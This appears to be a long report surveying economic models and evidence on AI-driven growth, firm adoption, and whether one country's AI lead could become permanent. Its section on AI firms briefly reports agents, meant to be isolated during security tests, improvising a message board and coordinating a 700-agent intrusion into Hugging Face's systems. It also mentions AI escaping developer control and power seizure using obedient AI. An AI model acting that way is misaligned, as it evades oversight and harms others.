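Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by only 19 percent. Over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. But the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with AI in it. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for substitution between capital and labour as a whole. The formula also assumes that output of the remaining tasks does not change. If some people who lost office jobs became nurses or electricians, that output would rise and the gain would be larger.

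Weak links also help to explain past growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so automating a task helps mainly because machines keep getting better at it. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed, even with all the later improvements in existing machines. However, these estimates rely on ChatGPT for data on which tasks machines took over and when. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum advantage across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

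In their forecasts, automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. If machines across the economy keep improving at their past rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5 percent a year.

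Between those extremes is a case in which people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth then explodes if a number Φ (phi), which measures how strongly progress feeds on itself, is above 1. Roughly:

Φ = (0.5 + 1.43 × x) ÷ 3

Here x is the percentage by which the share of tasks still done by people shrinks each year. The historical rate is 1.7 percent, and growth eventually explodes in this model if the rate exceeds about 1.75. The gap between the two is well within the error of the ChatGPT data. But crossing the threshold would barely matter on its own, since a simplified version of the model with a Φ of 1.05 and 2 percent growth takes a thousand years to reach infinity. With the computer industry's 4 percent a year, Φ is about 2 and the simplified version takes 23 years. Weak links stretch this to about 40 years in the full simulation.

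### If machines could do everything

Economists who think growth could explode use much the same theory. In the standard Solow growth model, a country that keeps adding machines gets less from each new one because it runs out of people to operate them. If machines can replace people in every task, investing in machines is equivalent to adding labour, so returns stop diminishing.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, an earlier report by Davidson (2021), defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. It argues that growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI that can replace workers would restore it, because an economy can use its extra output to build more computers.

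The end of diminishing returns doesn't guarantee growth anywhere near that. Once machines do everything, the stock of machines grows each year at:

share of output invested × output per unit of machines − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of output, that its capital is worth two and a half years of output, and that 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by only 3 percent a year. Explosive growth also requires people to invest much more or machines to become much more productive. If machine productivity rises by 5 percent a year from that starting point, output grows by 8 percent in the first year, 13 percent after ten years and 21 percent after twenty.

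The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such models depend on output rising exactly in proportion to capital. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in. This is true, but it can take a long time. With an exponent of one-third, output per machine halves once the stock of machines has grown about threefold. With an exponent of 0.95, the stock can grow about a millionfold before output per machine halves. The objection rules out explosive growth that lasts forever, but a takeoff doesn't require that.

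Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Robots that can build robots may therefore matter more to the economy than AI that improves its own software inside a laboratory.

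### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Several people in the AI industry expect far faster growth than most economists do. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect the economy to start doubling in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast.

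One suggestion is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, because it is hard to see from growth rates how large the changes are. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. A slow start makes these targets harder to reach. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, a tenfold increase by year 15 requires 25 percent a year for the remaining ten.

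Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

| Assumption | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AI quickly automates work across the whole economy | Technology, but also law and firms' willingness to change |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Demand, and supplies of land and materials |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Ownership, taxes and expectations |
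| AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much value | Technology on both sides, and security rules |
| AI research makes technology improve explosively | Mainly technology |

The assumption about fast automation is very hard to meet if tasks are strong complements. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Even if people's share then shrank by 4 percent a year, as it does at first in the computer-industry forecast, people would still do about a tenth of tasks 15 years later. Participants in an IMF workshop pointed to electricity grids, data centres and jobs that require someone to be physically present as constraints on near-term gains. But earlier machines each did a few things, whereas one AI model can take on many office tasks at once, and the same chips can switch between them. Past rates of automation may therefore be a poor guide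 for cognitive work, though they seem more useful for physical work such as plumbing.

Laws can also create weak links by requiring people to do tasks that machines could do. If a country required this for tasks that make up 5 percent of costs, perhaps in courts, hospitals and schools, then at a σ of 0.3 its output could rise at most 3.6-fold, however good the machines became. That is about the same increase as 29 years of 4.5 percent growth. People might reasonably want such laws even though they would slow takeoff.

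Growth statistics weight each product by what people spend on it. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more on things that AI can't supply. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described a "relational sector", in which customers pay partly for the involvement of a human. Live music would plausibly qualify. Taylor adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If most spending goes to human involvement and scarce land, measured growth will be slow even if AI is extremely capable.

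But a task can resist automation without limiting the rest of the economy. The economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. An economy without human violinists could still build power stations. Human violinists would limit growth only if people responded to cheaper power stations by spending nearly all their extra income on concerts. Whether they would do so depends largely on taste, and people's tastes when they are ten times richer are hard to predict.

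Customers may want the extra output but lack the money to buy it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who will buy it if AI replaces most workers and wages collapse as a share of income. Suppose output triples while labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. Total wages would halve, and the incomes of people who own capital would rise almost sevenfold. Those owners would have to consume or invest nearly seven times as much as before, or some of the output would go unsold. Firms that expected this might not build the extra capacity.

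A shortage of buyers is probably not a hard limit on growth, because investment is also spending. In an explosive-growth model, much of the output is machines that firms buy to make more machines. Firms will keep buying them only while they expect someone to buy the final product, but a government could tax the owners and pay everyone else an income. Wider ownership of shares would have a similar effect. A shortage would therefore be a failure of economic policy, and governments have some experience correcting such failures, though none on this scale.

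Cyber incidents matter for the same reason that weak links do. In the two-task economy, making one task ten times better raises output by 82 percent, while making it ten times worse cuts output by 82 percent. Jones concludes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. An AI that excelled only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a hospital. But cyber incidents seem the weakest of the five limits on growth. An attack that destroyed 5 percent of a year's output would reduce that year's growth from 12 percent to about 6 percent, and the economy could then recover. To keep growth low, attacks would have to be frequent or make people too afraid to connect AI to anything important.

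Explosive technological progress requires more than automating AI research, which has its own bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti assume that each doubling of the stock of ideas makes further progress eight times as hard, an estimate from past research that AI might change. The discoveries also have to improve the slow tasks. A thousandfold improvement in chip design does little to reduce the cost of caring for someone with dementia. But if Trammell and Korinek are right, complete automation of production would raise growth dramatically, and growth might reach double digits, without any explosion in research.

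The five assumptions are also correlated, which weakens the case against rapid growth. AI that can do nearly every job would probably also be good at research, and a government that let AI transform one industry might well let it transform others. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be 17 percent. If they always held or failed together, the chance would be 70 percent.

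### How soon the slow tasks disappear

Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Yet even Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, finds much of his case sensible but expects automation to come sooner. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's *GATE* model produces surges in growth more easily than expected. But *GATE* assumes a benevolent planner, so it cannot show whether private owners would keep investing after wages collapsed.

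The tasks that still need people would provide better evidence than rapid progress in mathematics or programming, which both sides expect. If robots began to build and repair other robots cheaply, the case for explosive growth would become much stronger, even if AI research had slowed down. If AI instead did nearly all office work while construction and care continued at their old speed, Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent might be too high.

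## How quickly firms and institutions adopt AI

Growth forecasts depend on when machines take over each task, which may be years after they are first able to do it. Before AI can help a hospital treat more patients, the hospital has to buy the system, train its staff, get legal approval and change its routines. If these steps take decades, a capability takeoff could finish before an economic one begins.

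### From invention to reorganized work

The best-known argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades. Narayanan, in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, follows a capability through four stages:

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
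|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product | A code editor with AI built in | Reliability | Trials of how much it helps |
| Early use | People making simple apps with it | Learning and safety | Surveys |
| Reorganized work | Software made for each user | Organizations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

Reliability matters because errors add up. An AI that gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent a step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, which is still too low for many jobs that nobody checks. Finding the remaining errors often requires using the AI in the real world. The essay *Lab vs. Life* compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing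 against itself. The cars took about two decades because developers needed data from each version's road trials to build the next.

Access to a product can spread much faster than the habit of using it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Better design solved that problem quickly, but it can do little about the last stage of adoption, when buyers have to approve the purchase, someone has to accept liability for mistakes, and regulators may need to change the rules. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

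### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

American factories began to use electric power in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. Many first replaced only the engine with an electric motor, which saved some energy but did not change how the work was done.

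Electric power brought large gains only when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build cheaper single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to tear down a building that still worked. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and only a little over half by the early 1920s.

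A firm that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is much like a factory with a new motor on its old shafts. The firm doesn't need a new building, though, so it could reorganize faster if its managers knew how and its staff agreed.

Reorganizing can also make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people sells $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. In the third year all 100 go back to serving customers, the new methods make them 20 percent more productive, and sales reach $12 million. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the *productivity J-curve*. It happens because statisticians count the cost of the redesign but not the value of what those ten people built.

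Poor productivity figures could therefore mean either that AI isn't much use or that firms are still investing in it. People could use the J-curve alone to explain away almost any disappointing result, so they also need evidence that firms are redesigning their work.

### Can slow organizations be avoided?

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen (2025) argues that much of the American economy faces little competitive pressure to adopt AI because governments run or subsidize it. He expects these sectors, including universities, to adopt AI slowly or use it badly. He also argues that they tend to grow as a share of the economy because of Baumol's cost disease.

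Cowen also expects people to limit the benefits of the AI they work with. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still has to approve the drugs. A user who can't tell a brilliant answer from a good one gains little from a better model. Electricity took up to forty years to spread. Cowen expects AI to spread faster, but he guesses it will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth. That would make people about 16 percent richer after 30 years than they would otherwise be. Rapid progress in AI does not contradict his forecast, because he is optimistic about the technology itself.

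*Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies. Earlier technologies forced people to rearrange their work, but a capable AI might adapt to existing ways of working. And if established organizations are slow, startups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI first and take their business. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. It raises concerns about what adversaries will do with AI in the meantime, since a country that delays may lose power to one that doesn't.

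The first reply works better for some obstacles than others. AI can do the work of converting old records, connecting incompatible systems, training staff and writing an application to a regulator, but it can't make a decision that belongs to someone else. Even if AI writes a flawless application overnight, the firm might still wait a year for an official to read it.

Replacing slow firms also takes time. Suppose AI-run firms start with 1 percent of a market, and their sales grow 50 percent a year relative to everyone else's. They will have half the market after about 11 years. If their relative sales double every year, it will take just under seven. Either shift would be much faster than the spread of electricity, but a capability takeoff lasting a year or two would end long before AI-run firms had half the market.

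### What firms had done by late 2026

Estimates of AI adoption range from a quarter of businesses to nine-tenths, largely because the surveys differ in their respondents and questions. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses, most of them small, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census results with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and data from Ramp, which handles payments for businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

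| Who | When | Share using or paying for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses of all sizes | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| American businesses with at least 250 employees | Six-survey average to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| American businesses in Ramp's data | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms of executives in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
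| Organizations of McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the Ramp figure as more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only its own customers. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census figures are the best guide to the typical American business, but they understate how many people work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau study, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32 percent when it weighted firms by their number of employees. Some employees also use AI at work without any formal decision by their employer.

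AI adoption is clearly rising, but changes to the Census Bureau's survey make the long-run trend hard to measure. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. In October 2026 it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey to comply with an executive order, which may confuse some respondents.

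Most firms made little use of AI. In the Census study, 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks, without replacing anyone. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89 percent said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok reports that almost 96 percent of American businesses saw no effect on employment from AI over six months, while the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

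This matches Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations well. It also suggests that most firms have not reached the expensive part of the J-curve, since a business that uses AI for a few tasks has hardly begun to redesign itself. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, close to Cowen's half a point a year. But they answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before they could have tried the much stronger models of 2026, and few had seen any effect to base a forecast on.

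### A hospital

American hospitals have many AI products to choose from. According to City Journal, the FDA has approved more than 1,200 AI applications, up from roughly 40 ten years earlier. Most of them help doctors read scans.

Making these products useful is harder. Epic, which makes software for medical records, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms, about 30 for every real case at one health system, according to Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare*. It became useful there only after a dedicated team began monitoring the alerts and telling other staff when a patient might be in danger.

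A better model would raise fewer false alarms, and it could probably do much of that team's monitoring. But the hospital would still have to train its clinicians, set up a way to report errors and check the tool's results against the vendor's claims, as AHRQ, a US health research agency, recommends. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) adds that three federal agencies regulate AI in health care, and that sellers' business plans often leave out the redesign of work that their product needs. Doctors also remain liable for malpractice. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and the reason is apparently not that anyone has found something radiologists do better than AI.

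A new AI-run hospital could not easily displace one that is slow to adopt AI. It would need a building, licences and agreements with insurers, and ambulance crews would have to be willing to take patients there.

Even so, health care has not been slow to start using AI. In Kent Applied's chart, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent between November 2025 and early October 2026, while the share of all businesses rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. This counts against a simple version of Cowen's argument, in which sheltered sectors adopt last. But the survey behind the chart counts any use, including dictating notes. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI in some way, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Hospitals seem willing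 to buy AI but much slower to let it change who makes medical decisions.

### A software company

Software companies face far fewer external obstacles to adopting AI, and their staff know the tools well, but early evidence that AI helped them was weak. In a trial by METR between February and June 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI. That August, METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, although both results were also compatible with no effect.

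The true gain was probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.) The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

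METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided this problem by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning which model they used. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The study was a small pilot on one task and did not measure the gain over working without AI, but it suggests that the 2025 results are badly out of date.

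AI can speed up programming without increasing a firm's software output by as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when firms adopted AI to separate its effect from other trends. Both coding assistants and more independent AI agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With agents, the problem was checking the code, as reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes a study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

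A software company can respond to this bottleneck much faster than a hospital can. It can improve its automatic tests, have AI do some of the reviewing, or decide that minor changes don't need a human reviewer. It usually doesn't need a regulator's permission to do so. If it does nothing, a competitor can start with a few people and some rented computers. The argument that fast firms will replace slow ones is therefore much stronger for software than for hospitals, and stronger still for AI research, where the developer is the first to use its own AI.

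### When AI can run a giant firm

Adoption could also be gradual for years and then suddenly speed up. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), shows how this might happen. It distinguishes *competence*, how well workers do their tasks, from *coordination*, how well they work together. Competence makes a firm of any size more productive. Coordination determines how large a firm can get before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals reduce output by more than an extra worker adds.

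In their main example, a firm of m workers with average coordination y produces:

output per worker = competence × gains from dividing up the work × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

As long as y is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows. The gains from dividing up the work level off, so there is a best size:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − y) − 1

| Coordination (y) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
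| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

The same improvement in coordination has a much larger effect when returns to scale are close to 1. Above 1, each worker becomes more productive as the firm grows, so in a large enough market a single giant firm of AI workers can undercut everyone else. Making the workers more competent without improving coordination would not produce this shift. Human firms can still survive in smaller markets, where demand is too low to justify a giant firm.

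People could lose their jobs suddenly well before any giant firm exists. In one version of the example, humans and AI work in the same firm, which gradually replaces its human specialists as AI gets more competent. In another, they work in separate firms, and all twelve human specialists keep their jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper and every human firm closes. At that point the best size for an AI firm is still about 11 workers.

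AI might eventually coordinate much better than people because copies of one model can share a goal and pass on everything they know about a task. Current systems are well short of this. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much, though these estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner. They also report that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar startups and have fewer layers of management. This matches what the economic model predicts when AI is competent but bad at coordinating. But AI agents can coordinate when nobody wants them to. During security tests in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated improvised a message board and organized a 700-agent intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

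Imas and colleagues present the giant firm as a possibility in a very simplified economy, not as a forecast, and they expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity to get in the way. Their model lets any firm rent as many copies of the AI as it wants at a fixed price, but a firm that tried to run a whole industry would probably run short of chips. The model also assumes that competition forces the giant firm to break even, but a real firm that controlled the best AI might not face that competition. The more robust point is that an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any current benchmark could reorganize an economy that had barely reacted to large gains in competence.

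### A takeoff that outsiders barely notice

There are already signs that AI laboratories are progressing rapidly while everyone else adopts AI slowly. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity, and less than a year later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Slow adoption would still hold developers back if it left them short of money for chips. So far it hasn't, because customers pay for AI long before they have reorganized their work around it. Frontier companies' revenue grew several-fold in 2025 even though most businesses used AI for only a few tasks. That revenue can fund the research feedback loop even if hospitals have not yet changed how they treat patients.

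Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. This argument is convincing for medical errors and most job losses, which depend on somebody adopting the system. It is much less convincing for an AI that escapes its developer's control or helps someone attack a computer network, since neither requires a customer. Developers also deploy AI internally, where outsiders have few chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that an AI cannot overcome limits in the outside world by improving its own design, but they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI succeeds in repeatedly improving itself.

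Outsiders would have little evidence of how far AI research had been automated. Sarma and colleagues think indirect signals would be far less reliable than monitoring inside the laboratories. Even with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, METR found that much of what the company redacted had several plausible interpretations. Adoption surveys and growth figures would be even less informative, because they reflect customers' use of models that the developer may have surpassed months earlier.

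Meanwhile, AI would keep gaining abilities that nobody outside the labs uses. If a new law, a war or better coordination between AI agents then removed the main obstacle to adoption, firms could adopt several years of progress at once, at least in office work, which needs no new buildings. A government that waited for productivity figures to rise before preparing might start when the capability takeoff was nearly over.

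## Could one country's lead become permanent?

Countries that industrialized early got far ahead of the rest, but none has stayed ahead for good. Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution shrank as other countries copied its machines. Some researchers think a lead in AI could instead grow until one country produces nearly all of the world's output.

Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative and tentative. He was looking for a way for one country to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. In his scenario, the leading country's economy becomes so large that the others no longer matter.

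### Why a larger economy might grow faster

When two countries both grow by 3 percent a year, the one that is twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson expects this to change once machines can do both mental and physical work, because output could then pay for more machine labour. Growth would become *superexponential*, meaning that the percentage rate would itself keep rising. His simplest equation for this is:

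Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.05 and starting outputs of 1 and 0.5, the equation gives:

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio of outputs |
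|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 0.67 | 3.3% | 3 |
| 18 | 10 | 50% | 0.91 | 4.5% | 11 |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 20, so the equation must stop holding before then. The follower is on the same path, always 20 years behind, and reaches an output of 10 in year 38. Their gap in output still widens because 20 years of progress matters more and more, much as Kokotajlo argued about a project that hoards its innovations.

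Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce the vast majority of the world's output.

### Trade and missing industries

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade with each other grow more like a single, larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters traded among themselves and had the same technology, they would start out growing three times as fast and leave the United States behind. To make its lead permanent, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, or enough allies to make up the difference.

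Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (The share can't rise eightfold from 25 percent, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would reach 73 percent.) Even reaching half would be hard. To do it in a decade, the United States would have to grow by about 15 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. However, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

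Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its output then doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that still let it pull ahead.

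His example assumes that everyone suffers equally. Suppose the leader begins with 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only half of theirs. The two sides then have equal output, and the leader has lost its majority. The country that relies on the most complicated supply chains might well lose the most.

Much depends on how quickly AI could rebuild the missing industries. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader suggested that a company with superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it or bribe its employees. Davidson replied that such firms keep their secrets on offline machines and in people's heads, and that building a substitute from ASML's suppliers would still take months.

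### What it would take to stop copying

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. The leader has to discover each technology, while everyone else can buy it, steal it or work out how it was done. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States while they were catching up. In AI, OpenAI made systems like its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model.

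Copying is a strong objection because it shortens the follower's delay. If the follower in the example above could reach each level of output one year after the leader instead of 20, the leader's economy in year 18 would be 1.5 times as large as the follower's, not 11 times. The ratio would still rise, but it would reach 11 only when the leader's economy was 200 times its original size.

To stop other countries from catching up, the leading country's government would have to ban its companies from selling AI services and machines abroad, even though those sales made the country richer. The companies would be competing fiercely for foreign customers, who might buy from a rival country instead. Davidson also points out that most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI would be most valuable if it could direct them, for example by telling German workers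 how to build better robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots there.

One reader replied that superintelligent systems would design machines that humans couldn't understand, or that would be obsolete by the time anyone copied them. Davidson answered that the countries that were behind would have powerful AI too. So they mainly disagree about whether other countries would get similar AI in time. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months supports Davidson for now, though it covers only models that outsiders can test.

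He describes two ways a country might achieve the necessary coordination. A small group could seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and forbid the sales. Or the United States and its allies could shut out authoritarian countries by extending their controls on chip exports. He thinks the alliance is more likely, and adds that a bloc led by China could do the same. An alliance would give up less trade than a country acting alone, but its members would have to keep cooperating for years while their companies lost sales.

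### From a long lead to a permanent one

Allies might also worry about who would be excluded next. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and five more rounds would leave a bloc of two. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks this objection fails if a shared ideology holds the bloc together, or if the bloc is a single country whose government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

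Even a country that produced 99 percent of world output might not keep its position. If technology has limits, the leader would eventually reach them and slow down, and other countries would catch up. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to take something that others couldn't copy. Davidson suggests the resources of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of that energy and keep it even after losing its technical lead.

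A country with only 60 percent of output would not gain a much larger share unless reaching space early let it keep other countries out, and Davidson leaves open whether it would. The other countries would have strong reasons to resist. His argument that a lead could become permanent therefore depends on law and military power in space as well as on growth.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it had $1 trillion of factories and robots and nine months before a rival's AI caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it. Davidson expected it to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the company could have much better AI by the time the race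 began, but he would still bet against the company outgrowing the world.

### Four thousand simulated futures

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models how a lead might grow or fade. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that feeds on itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. His model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. When hardware is plentiful and any head start has worn off, the core of the model is:

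yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × quality gap − d × deployment gap

Here b measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, c how much better AI increases deployment, and d how quickly the follower catches up in deployment. If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, a is positive and the lead always grows. If copying is stronger, a is negative and the lead grows only if b × c is larger than d times the size of a. For example, if a is −0.2 and d is 0.2, b × c must exceed 0.04 for the lead to grow. The lead fades if b and c are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) but grows if they are both 0.3 (a product of 0.09).

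A lead can therefore become decisive in three ways:

- In an intelligence explosion, the research feedback loop makes a positive.
- In a *development flywheel*, the leader learns from using its AI, which improves the AI and leads to more use.
- With a *hardware moat*, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, even if the technology itself spreads freely.

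Sytsma ran the model for 20 years with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Starting from equality, this requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The results varied with the length of the leader's head start and with how quickly investment followed productivity:

| Head start | Runs with a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs with a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
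|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
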